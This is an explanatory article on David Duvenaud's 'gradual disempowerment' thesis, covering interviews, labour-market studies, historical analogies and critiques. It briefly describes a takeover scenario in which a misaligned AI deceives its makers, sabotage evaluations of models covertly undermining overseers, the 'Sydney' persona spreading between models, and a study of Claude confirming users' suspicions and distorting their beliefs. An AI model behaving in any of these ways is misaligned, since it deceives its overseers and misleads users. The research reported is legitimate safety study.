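# David Duvenaud on gradual disempowerment: how people could lose power to AI that obeys them

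## Who David Duvenaud is and what he means by gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work people now do in each. It could happen without an AI rebellion or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann, Turan, Krueger and Duvenaud, 2025) introduced the term. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has since explained and defended the argument in several interviews. He thinks people could end up with a civilisation that no longer serves them even if every AI does what its operators want.

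### From alignment tests to life after AGI

Duvenaud's background is in machine learning, and he calls himself an amateur in the economics, history and political science that the subject requires. He has tenure and holds a chair at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. In a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025 and released in January 2026, he said tenure exists so that he can pursue "some crazy direction that most people disagree with".

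Before Duvenaud turned to gradual disempowerment, he worked on alignment, which in AI research means making an AI pursue the goals of the people or group it works for. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, writes that Duvenaud led the "alignment evals" team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Such teams test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Duvenaud told Wiblin that research on sudden loss of control is still badly underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment is even more neglected, though far harder to make progress on.

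Duvenaud became interested in the slower problem through a question he asked people at several AI companies. If their company succeeded in building an aligned AGI, how would that system come to be running a country, and on whose behalf? (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work a person can do, at least as well.) Duvenaud guessed that the government would ask for a version that never refuses its orders, and would get it one way or another. In a forum comment, he wrote that over two years he had asked many people at the major labs to describe a good future after AGI in some detail, and that almost none had thought much about it.

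This is his own account of private conversations, and he gives no numbers. It fits what he said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, after a workshop he co-organised in July 2025, that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He told 80,000 Hours that most of the people he talks to in the industry are sympathetic but aren't sure how a single company could deal with the problem. He finds his remaining university colleagues more dismissive, and suspects this is because those who took AGI seriously have mostly left for the labs.

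### The argument of the paper

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems, to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. An economy can be fairly well aligned in this sense and still be unjust, but they leave its ethics aside. They claim only that today's economies, states and cultures broadly produce outcomes people want, and that nothing guarantees this will last.

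People keep institutions aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest happens without anyone intending it, because armies, tax offices and factories run on human labour and thinking, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended part matters more, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

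Leverage is the ability to secure good treatment because others need your work, taxes, military service or consent. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", as Duvenaud put it to 80,000 Hours. In the paper's account, states have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide even while they depended on human beings. But that dependence left people with some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, this limit on how badly people could be treated would disappear.

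Duvenaud and his co-authors argue that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI. Each step that makes an institution less reliant on people also weakens their influence over it, including the influence they exert deliberately. A strike, for example, has little force when the employer can use machines instead. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

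According to the paper, people would let this happen because of competitive pressure, which makes firms, states or groups adopt what works best against rivals, whether or not they like it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers risks falling behind one that does not. Duvenaud says that once machines operate better than human surgeons, putting a human in charge of surgery will look like letting a child do it on Take Your Kid to Work Day. He thinks this would hold even in a society where everybody loved humans and wanted to empower them.

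Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions can be relied on to keep one another in check, for example by voters using the state to rein in companies. The economy, state and culture can influence one another for the worse as easily as for the better. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. Using one institution to fix another can also just shift the problem. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to each person, people can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them, and the state has "gained economic leverage over humans". And because every institution has an incentive to replace people at the same time, there may be no sound one left to fix the others.

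The point about the shifted burden is stronger, because it applies to the remedy most people would try first. The tobacco case is weaker than it looks. It shows that influence can run the wrong way for decades, but many governments eventually regulated the industry through those same channels. The case still supports the authors' strict claim that nobody should assume the checks will hold.

Duvenaud and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities even though the economy appears wealthy. The co-authors would consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes a lot of land, energy and material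 that might be put to other uses. They propose measuring the loss of influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence and studying how to align whole societies, but concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their argument are older. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the evolutionary erosion of human values among existential risks. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning helps people get what they can measure at the expense of what they want. In 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a web of automated companies that trade mainly with each other until none has a commercial reason to protect human well-being. Kulveit and colleagues combined the economy, the state and culture in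 a single argument and added the claim that losses in one speed up losses in the others. Duvenaud credits Kulveit with the part on culture.

### Takeover, coup and unemployment

In the standard story of AI catastrophe, a misaligned system deceives its makers, then abruptly seizes a decisive advantage. Reliable alignment would prevent that but not gradual disempowerment, because societies could drift away from human interests even if each AI did exactly what its operator asked.

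Duvenaud's position is more modest than the phrase "alignment isn't enough" suggests. He calls aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, since good advice from loyal AIs might help people see the trouble coming and organise against it. But he doubts that rivals could agree on, and keep to, a course that would put any of them at a disadvantage if they followed it alone. Plenty of people saw the First World War coming, for example, and tried but failed to prevent it. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have fully loyal AIs, because these could organise a very effective protest. Better advice would make coordination easier and stronger competition would make it harder, and he says it is not at all clear which effect would be larger.

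*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups the paper with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work as alternatives to sudden takeover scenarios. Kasirzadeh expects damage to accumulate until some event triggers an irreversible collapse, whereas the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such trigger. The critique also identifies an assumption common to such accounts, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. This assumption matters because if AI stalled at a level where firms and armies still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep much of their leverage.

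A coup is a different danger because particular people plot it. Today a would-be dictator has to win over commanders and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. With a robot army, Duvenaud says, a few people with administrator access might be enough. Gradual disempowerment could happen without a plot, through firms and officials following ordinary incentives. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future includes both. People would gradually lose influence until much of the military is automated, and then a coup or some other fast seizure of power would follow. The paper was meant to show that people could lose just as much without that last step.

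Gradual disempowerment can be confused with unemployment because Duvenaud usually begins with jobs. Someone laid off in an ordinary recession loses a wage, but society still runs on human work, so they can expect to be useful again. Income from the state makes up for much of the loss. In Duvenaud's scenario, almost nobody's work is needed, and even a generous income doesn't restore the leverage that came from being needed. People might live very well on a universal basic income for years and have no means of defending it.

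### Institutions against people, or machines against people?

When Wiblin suggested that the framing puts a lot of weight on human versus AI control, Duvenaud objected that the paper is about "the alignment of our current institutions" and how it weakens as AI replaces the people inside them. He cares less about who is in charge. He would fear a human dictator who had no need of citizens, but would not be very afraid of a government of machines if people were still indispensable in some important roles.

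Duvenaud's correction is a clear and consistent account of his own view, but it goes a little far as a description of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues do warn that people may in practice surrender much of their power to AI systems, and one of their proposed remedies is to limit how much influence AI accumulates. Still, the correction means that showing humans still sign the laws and own the companies would not answer Duvenaud. He would want to know whether those laws and companies still had a reason to serve everyone else.

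It also explains why he fears losing things that give no competitive advantage, such as children's laughter, the family farm and particular languages. He expects them to disappear unless people manage to steer their institutions into protecting them. The abilities to see, remember and communicate don't need protection, because any successful being will probably have them.

### The interviews

Duvenaud emphasizes different things with different interviewers. The earliest dated conversation, from 1 March 2025, is with Daniel Filan, whose podcast AXRP covers research on existential risk from AI. It starts with sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model could covertly undermine the people overseeing it, and turns to life after AGI at 12:26. The next, *Politics and Power Post-Automation*, is about the political side. It is an episode from 25 September 2025 of ForeCast, the podcast of the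 research group Forethought.

The Existential Hope Podcast's *David Duvenaud on the Cruxes and Possibilities of Post AGI Futures*, which the Foresight Institute dates to October 2025, also covers liberalism and institutional design. Topics in its notes include why liberalism may fail once people are no longer needed, how claimants could game UBI "into absurdity", and what institutions might protect people when incentives do not. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, released on 23 December 2025, Duvenaud spends roughly ten minutes each on property, culture and the state. According to the institute's notes, he also discusses why aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular. He talks with Daniel Faggella in The Trajectory's *What are Humans Even Good For in Five Years?* (undated), part of a series on the early experience of AGI.

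The 80,000 Hours interview lasts more than two and a half hours and covers the widest range of topics, from jobs to the settlement of space. Duvenaud is also most open there about how unfinished the argument is. He told Wiblin that he had come on partly to offer an "insultingly naive version" of the analysis, hoping to provoke economists, historians and sociologists into producing a better one.

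## Jobs, ownership and culture: reasoning from incentives and early observations

Most people depend on work for both income and influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, while consumer spending makes up about 70%. People do most of the work, and their wages let them decide much of what the economy produces. If AI did the work instead, money would by default no longer go mainly to workers, and they would lose much of that influence.

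### Why employers might stop hiring people

Past machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over that other work too. AI also has advantages that don't depend on being cleverer than people. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI and pay only for the computing. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few such obligations for an AI.

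The shift could start before AI is good enough to complete it. Students and employers who expect machines to take over a kind of work have less reason to pay for training in it. That makes skilled people scarcer and the machines more attractive. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that there would be "no alpha in humans", using the investor's term for above-market returns. He expects investors to ask why anyone should fund universities when automation pays better.

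Economists' standard objection is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, a machine can't spend the same hour on two jobs, so it makes sense to leave people the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest. Duvenaud accepts the principle, saying that there is always more work worth doing and that in theory people could always find some of it at some wage.

Duvenaud replies that hiring a person costs more than the wage. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine can do a day's office work for $5. No employer would pay a person more than that for the same work, and if checking and correcting the person's work cost $6, the employer wouldn't hire them even for free. Duvenaud's own example is that firms wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, even if it were legal. He thinks adults will come to seem just as unreliable compared with machines.

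Wiblin thought mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive, but he saw this as only a delay. Firms would eventually redesign factories and offices around AIs that work too fast for people to keep up with, and the machines might cost less to run than a person costs to feed. Comparative advantage is a good reason to doubt that work will vanish soon, but it doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on.

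Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, good wages now are only weak evidence against the argument, and the argument is harder to test.

### What the hiring figures show

By late 2026, American employers were hiring fewer office workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed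 across the broader economy.

According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), output in the core white-collar sectors, which produce over 40% of the US total, kept growing while their employment fell 1.9% from its November 2022 peak. Duvenaud's argument would lead us to expect this, but the analysis again comes from the Burning Glass Institute, so it isn't independent support.

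The institute's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, as an economist who trusts comparative advantage would expect.

Payroll records offer a better way to separate the effects of AI from those of the business cycle. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a company that cut back everywhere because of interest rates should not distort the result. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell 16% in relative terms, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The changes were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assisting the worker.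 *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar pattern. Among new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, measured exposure by how people use Claude across 321 occupations. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that employers adjusted mainly through jobs and much less through pay. Counting everyone in an occupation could hide job losses among the youngest workers, which might reconcile the two results on jobs but wouldn't explain why the studies differ on wages.

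There is fairly good evidence that employers want fewer beginners. This is relevant to the worry about skills, because people who never get a first job don't become experienced workers. But experienced people have mostly kept their jobs so far, and a 1.9% fall is very far from an economy that needs almost no human workers.

Some people in the policy debate have already reached Duvenaud's point about leverage through a different argument. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments for lost jobs, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better treatment.

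### Could people live on what they own?

Wiblin raised the argument that if people own the AIs, the profits belong to people, who might be richer than ever. Duvenaud agreed that a good outcome probably includes well-designed arrangements to keep the surplus available to people, but he thinks such arrangements are more fragile than they look.

Financial losses would also become permanent. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. Once nobody will buy their labour, they have only what they own, and anyone who starts with nothing depends on redistribution and the politics around it. The economist Phil Trammell makes a related argument on Forethought's podcast that under full automation, capital replaces workers instead of making them more valuable, so inheritance and family dynasties matter far more.

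Owners can also miss out on new wealth because they have no way to invest in the companies creating it. Duvenaud pointed out in August 2025 that an ordinary person who believed in AI couldn't directly buy into Anthropic or xAI because both were private companies, though nobody had set out to exclude the public. He expects more such closed "bubbles" as the economy speeds up. He also doubts that AIs would go without legal personhood forever if they were the most productive and persuasive beings around. Once AIs could hold wealth, they might well earn better returns on it than people do.

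Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet a huge new source of wealth developed largely without them. Speaking from memory, he says that "as far as I understand" they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. The precedent is a loose fit, because landowners with coal under their fields or a growing town nearby could profit greatly from industry without running any of it. If the comparison holds at all, it shows that owners can fall behind others, but not that they lose what they have.

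Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. He worries that people would be the nominal heads of an economy they neither run nor understand.

Guive Assadi thinks that position could be safe. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI labs environments for training their models. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be free to earn wages, make contracts and own any property a person can, such as shares or land. He assumes that people may do no useful work, but thinks they would still be safe because the AIs would rely on the same property system, and robbing one class of owners would frighten all the others.

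Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves. He argues that the main reason they don't is that everyone would then wonder who was next. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%.

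Filan objected that property rights are useful because they let productive people plan and invest. If people produced nothing, AIs could end people's property rights and keep the system for everyone who was still productive. The Russian example has the same problem, since the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from an economy that still depended on human work. Assadi replied that even productive AIs will become obsolete. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it will want to keep its savings, so it has reason to oppose any rule that allows property to be taken from the unproductive.

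This answers Filan, but only if AI progress continues and older AIs remain separate owners with something to lose. Filan suggested that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they needn't fear obsolescence. Fear of being next also protects much better against outright seizure than against a tax or new wealth going to somebody else.

People could keep all their property and still fall far behind as the economy grows. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that they now consume everything the economy produces. The economy then doubles ten times, making it 1,024 times larger, while people's total consumption grows tenfold. If the population stays the same, people are ten times richer on average, but their consumption is only 10/1,024 of the economy, or about 1%. They might be happy with this, but the other 99% of economic activity would serve something else.

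### When keeping people alive looks wasteful

Duvenaud expects this stage to be pleasant and possibly long. Goods and services get cheaper, people enjoy their luxury apartments, and there isn't much pressure to take anything more from them. The danger comes once the machine economy has doubled enough times to run short of something people also need, such as land or power.

In the same invented example, land rents that rose in line with the economy would be 1,024 times higher while incomes were ten times higher, so land would cost about 100 times as much relative to income. A family that once spent 5% of its income on land would need about five times its income to stay there. A family that owned its plot could afford to stay, unless it had to pay tax on the plot's new value.

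Duvenaud thinks someone would object to a small group of people living happily on an acre. The society around them might come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same energy and sunlight could support perhaps millions of virtual beings that many consider more deserving. People already defend property taxes with a similar argument, that they push older owners out of houses larger than they need and make room for new families. Kulveit and colleagues add that once people make up too little of the market, firms might stop maintaining the supply chains for food and other bulky goods people need, even while entertainment stays cheap and plentiful.

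Wiblin asked why anyone would bother to take the Earth from people, since it is a tiny part of the solar system's resources and people would surely have secured a share by then. Duvenaud asked who would make that deal. A monkey whose jungle borders a growing city might be safe if a single government chose to protect the forest, but if the city grows one household at a time, somebody eventually lives next door and wants the last bit of land. The argument for this later stage therefore depends more on whether anyone can make a promise on behalf of everybody than on AI.

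### How culture could stop serving people

Kulveit's part of the argument is about culture, including beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as patterns that compete to spread. Some help the people who carry them, as recipes and currency do, and others exploit those people. But all have needed human carriers, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex.

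He thinks this check has already weakened, for reasons unrelated to AI. Societies are now rich enough to survive bad norms, and the world is close to having a single culture, so there are fewer rival groups to replace those that go wrong. AI could weaken the check further by making people unnecessary for passing culture on. AIs would make culture for one another, so fast that people would have little time to learn which ideas were harmful.

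One small precedent is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that unrelated models can adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. They consider the harm small, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the character. People did most of the spreading, so Sydney is at best a hint of culture that machines sustain by themselves.

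Duvenaud also expects many people to take the AIs' side. AIs will make impressive work and be good company, and people with few prospects may find that campaigning for AI rights is their best option. He allows that they might be right to do so. Those who speak up for human interests could then look like reactionaries. There would also be a strong incentive to persuade people not to use any votes or vetoes they still had that mattered.

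Wiblin relayed an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that if people still have most of the money, they will remain the main customers for culture even when AIs make all of it, so their tastes will continue to shape it. On this view, cultural disempowerment mostly follows from economic disempowerment. Duvenaud agreed that the culture people want would have a niche as long as they have resources, but he thought it would be small compared with a faster and much larger exchange among machines, which could overwhelm it "in a million different ways".

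Davidson's argument is more convincing about the supply of culture. In the doubling example, people spend ten times today's entire output, which would pay for a great many novels. The objection is weaker where it takes people's tastes as given. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture forms preferences as well as reflecting them, so people could pay for exactly what they want after AIs had done much to shape those wants.

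### A retired model and 1.5 million conversations

Duvenaud's favourite early example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI tried to retire in August 2025 when it released GPT-5. Many users had formed intense relationships with the older model, and in his telling the company couldn't ignore their outcry. No one had planned it, but people had ended up directing resources to an AI because they were attached to it.

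When Wiblin said he couldn't see how this was disempowerment, Duvenaud agreed that in itself it wasn't. People wanted more GPT-4o and they got it. If anything, the episode supports Davidson, because customers made a company change course. It does show that a fairly weak model can attract loyal defenders without anyone intending it, but not how common such attachment is or whether it would outlast a real conflict of interest.

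*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Duvenaud co-wrote, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study looked for exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions at odds with their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers read summaries of clusters of conversations rather than private chats.

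Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the user wanted a suspicion confirmed and Claude confirmed it. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Signs that harm had occurred were rarer. The researchers found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, people seemed to regret something they had done, such as sending a message Claude had written and then feeling "it wasn't me".

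Sharma and colleagues think these last figures are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chat to say they regret something. The ratings could also overstate the problem, since most of them concern what a conversation could do to someone; a transcript rarely reveals a person's values. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" and "severe" would count as agreement. The sample covers one week of one company's consumer product.

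In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers don't know what caused the rise, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. The approval ratings matter more for the dispute with Davidson, because if people like being told what to think, their spending choices won't protect their judgement.

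None of this measures a society's loss of influence, and Sharma and colleagues say they study something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Someone could see the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no leverage over their employer or government. Sharma and colleagues connect their work to gradual disempowerment by proposing that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the combined work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it. They have not tested whether that happens.

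### Owning the AI that replaces you

Duvenaud advises Workshop Labs, a company that grew out of "The intelligence curse", an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about what happens to people once their work has no value. He told 80,000 Hours that each person would upload their data to a secure private store, and the company would use it to train an assistant that knows their work, something like a digital clone. The person would pay the hosting costs and keep whatever the clone earned. Duvenaud contrasts this with Mechanize, Assadi's employer, which he says wants to teach all skills to one central system, so that the returns go to far fewer owners.

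Wiblin wondered why anyone would hire a copy of him when they could have the smartest AI available. Duvenaud said that in the long run they wouldn't. People know useful things about their own businesses and relationships, and a clone would let them profit from that knowledge for a bit longer, but its value eventually "goes to zero".

He also worries that the company could speed up the process it wants to soften, because every clone makes it easier to do without a person. He told Drago and Laine that, like Anthropic, they would do good as a more careful alternative to reckless competitors, but would also do harm by "doing almost the same thing". The founders are looking for a way to bind themselves to doing only the good part, but Duvenaud said it wasn't clear what that could look like.

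## Why governments might stop serving people: history and models of rival states

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that citizens already have only weak control over their governments, even in democracies. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those states needed their people, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. He therefore worries more about people becoming dispensable than about whether a person or a machine governs them.

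A government's need for its people guarantees them very little by itself. Duvenaud says that even North Korea has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He adds that the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people. But in Cambodia, which he names as a possible record, most estimates put deaths under the Khmer Rouge at between a fifth and a quarter of the population. Slave-owning societies also needed the people they enslaved. The part of Duvenaud's claim about good treatment depends on freedom being good for growth.

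Duvenaud doesn't expect voters to stop the change. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but whoever wins, a government that thinks it can't risk slowing automation won't slow it. He says nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Swiss voters did reject a ban on them in 1962, but no nuclear power put the decision to its voters.

In the forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning by pointing out that everyone was starving while the state built gold statues to "AI gods". Duvenaud answered that such politicians might well win but then find they had no workable way to keep their promises. His answer is convincing only if competition really does leave governments little choice.

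### Muskets, kings, oil and trucks

Duvenaud takes his main historical argument from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the 1700s, armies of musketeers were outcompeting knights and poorly armed peasants, and Prussia began educating its people so that they could serve in such armies. The elites didn't want a more capable population, but competition with other states forced them to accept one.

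The usual account of how European states developed supports only part of this. According to Hariri and Wingender's summary in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, muskets took little training to use, so rulers needed large numbers of soldiers, and officials to tax, recruit and supply them. To pay for this, rulers granted rights to their creditors, and representation in return for taxes and conscription. People gained from being needed, but schooling wasn't the main reason. Nor did schooling soon bring Prussians much power. Prussia ordered compulsory schooling in 1763 but kept a voting system weighted towards the rich until 1918.

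Duvenaud's second case is the English monarchy. Kings who once held all the power became figureheads as decisions moved to Parliament and the free press. He calls this change very gradual, but leaves out a civil war, the beheading of one king and the flight of another. His theory fits the cause of the change better than its pace, because kings needed money for wars and Parliament could refuse it.

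The monarchy shows that a title can outlast its power. It is a poor guide to how badly people who lose power might fare, though, because the royal family still lives in palaces. Commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett similarly says that people generally don't regard the aristocracy's relative decline as a bad thing. But kings and aristocrats lost power to other people, and the country still needed people.

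Duvenaud uses oil-rich countries as examples of states that can do without most citizens' work. Political scientists call a government that lives on income like oil revenue a rentier state. He says that in Saudi Arabia the princes' many cousins hold comfortable make-work jobs but have little room for politics, and anyone who causes trouble is likely to lose at least their job. He cites Norway as "the same thing done well", because a strong democratic government was able to commit to sharing the money.

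Norway had been a democracy for decades before it struck oil in 1969, so the comparison suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. But neither country stopped needing workers. Norway still taxes a large working population, and Saudi Arabia relies on millions of foreign workers, who have fewer rights than its citizens. This complicates Duvenaud's argument, because the Saudi state treats many of the workers it needs worse than citizens whose labour it could spare. Workers have little leverage if an employer can send them home and replace them, however much the country needs workers as a group.

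Duvenaud's Canadian examples are closer to anecdotes. He thinks health officials would have kept COVID lockdowns in place longer if the economy hadn't needed people back at work. By his account, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods in the summer of 2025 because of fire risk but let industry carry on. In 2022, truckers who objected to a vaccine rule at the US border parked in the capital and honked for weeks. He says nobody will have big trucks to protest with in the future.

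The truckers had less leverage than this implies. The government invoked emergency powers, police cleared the streets and the vaccine rule stayed until the autumn. Lockdowns also ended for reasons besides the economy, such as vaccination and public impatience. Duvenaud's reading would need evidence of what ministers considered when they decided to reopen.

### Can the history run in reverse?

Duvenaud calls the Prussian story "maybe evidence that the same thing can happen in reverse". Hariri and Wingender come closest to testing this. They recorded when each country adopted 29 important arms technologies from the early 19th century on. Tanks and aircraft do far more damage per soldier than muskets, so governments that had them no longer needed mass armies and had less reason to trade political rights for conscription. Modern arms also made it easier for a small loyal force to hold off a crowd.

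Hariri and Wingender found that, among autocracies with similar income per person, those with more advanced arms than the median were half as likely to become democracies. Popular resistance made democratisation significantly more likely only where arms technology wasn't ahead of economic development. In data from 1850 to 2010, countries whose weapons had outpaced their economic development also had more violent repression and more corrupt bureaucracies.

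This is good evidence that rulers concede less when they need fewer soldiers and can put down revolts more easily. But it mostly concerns countries that hadn't yet made the concessions, and Duvenaud's argument also requires that countries that did make them will take them back. Western European states acquired the same tanks and aircraft, and many later ended conscription, yet their citizens still vote. Those citizens also still work and pay taxes, so their governments still depend on them and the argument hasn't been fully tested.

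An institution may last for different reasons than the ones that created it. People can use their votes to defend the right to vote, and they have courts and parties that an 18th-century Prussian lacked. Wiblin similarly said that a Britain without jobs wouldn't immediately cancel its elections, and Duvenaud agreed that support for democracy would erode gradually. Goodwill alone didn't produce these rights, so we have reason not to count on it alone to preserve them. But we can't tell from the history whether they would last ten years or two hundred once governments no longer needed their citizens.

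### Does rivalry force states to cut welfare?

Wiblin also doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to make a president take away people's freedoms. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, addressed part of this question at the July 2025 workshop, where he presented joint work with Dafoe. Schaeffer (2025) summarized the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects some institutions over others. If competition is strong enough, a seemingly harmless technology can leave people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare.

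Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The premises are close to truisms, but the conclusion isn't, because competition can also favour institutions that help people. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* gives the standard explanation of how it did so in the past. Outside threats gave rulers and their subjects a shared reason to pool resources, and the administration that developed to raise taxes could then provide other public goods. MacInnes's argument therefore needs a technology that makes spending on people a competitive disadvantage. AI that replaces workers could plausibly do this, since spending on schools and hospitals would no longer increase output.

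Competition can push states in different directions. Gennaioli and Voth, in *State Capacity*, used data on 374 battles to study how money came to matter more in European warfare. As competition intensified, weaker states became more likely to fall behind, and many invested less in their ability to collect taxes rather than copying the winners.

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, directly rebutted MacInnes at the workshop. He used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when the more successful ones multiply. According to Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Patell argued that with only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that both powers in the model still spend a lot on their citizens. He also said he was delighted that somebody had taken a position clear enough for somebody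 else to rebut.

A simple example (not Patell's model) shows one way two rivals could manage this. Suppose each has a budget of 100 and spends 40 on welfare and 60 on arms. If one moves 20 from welfare to arms, it leads by 80 to 60. Once the other does the same, neither is ahead and both have halved their welfare spending. A government that expects its rival to respond quickly has little reason to start. With twenty states, each finds it much harder to be sure that all the others will hold back.

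The restraint breaks down if a short lead is enough to win outright, which might be true of advanced AI. It also depends on both governments wanting to spend money on their people. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* gives reason to doubt that foreign rivals make rulers extract more, since leaders in its model maximise their resources whatever the level of outside competition. If leaders do behave this way, a truce between two powers would do little for citizens whom neither government needed.

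Some historical evidence suggests that the number of rivals matters. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers the past two hundred years, reports that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. That makes a two-power world look somewhat less dangerous than one with many powers. But Duvenaud thinks competition also happens within states, so companies and political factions would still be competing inside each of Patell's two powers.

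### Campaigning for a share of the pot

Duvenaud expects a UBI to make groups within a country compete for larger shares of it. Suppose ten groups share a pot of $1,000 equally, so each gets $100. One group spends $10 on a campaign and raises its share to $130, which leaves the other nine with about $97 each. They respond with $10 campaigns of their own, and the shares return to $100, leaving each group with $90 after costs. If the first group had instead spent its $10 making something worth $30, it would have been $20 better off and the others would have lost nothing.

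The amount available to share among citizens might grow very quickly as the machine economy expands. But Duvenaud argues that citizens wouldn't be causing that growth, so one group could still get a larger share only at another's expense. He grants that people could all gain by persuading the government, or the AIs, to increase the total.

A strictly equal payment would remove the contest between groups in this example, but people could still fight over who counts as a recipient. Wiblin pointed out that some families might have very many children at everyone else's expense, so the state would probably have to restrict births or decide which new beings qualify. Duvenaud agreed that unrestricted reproduction would make the system unstable in the long run.

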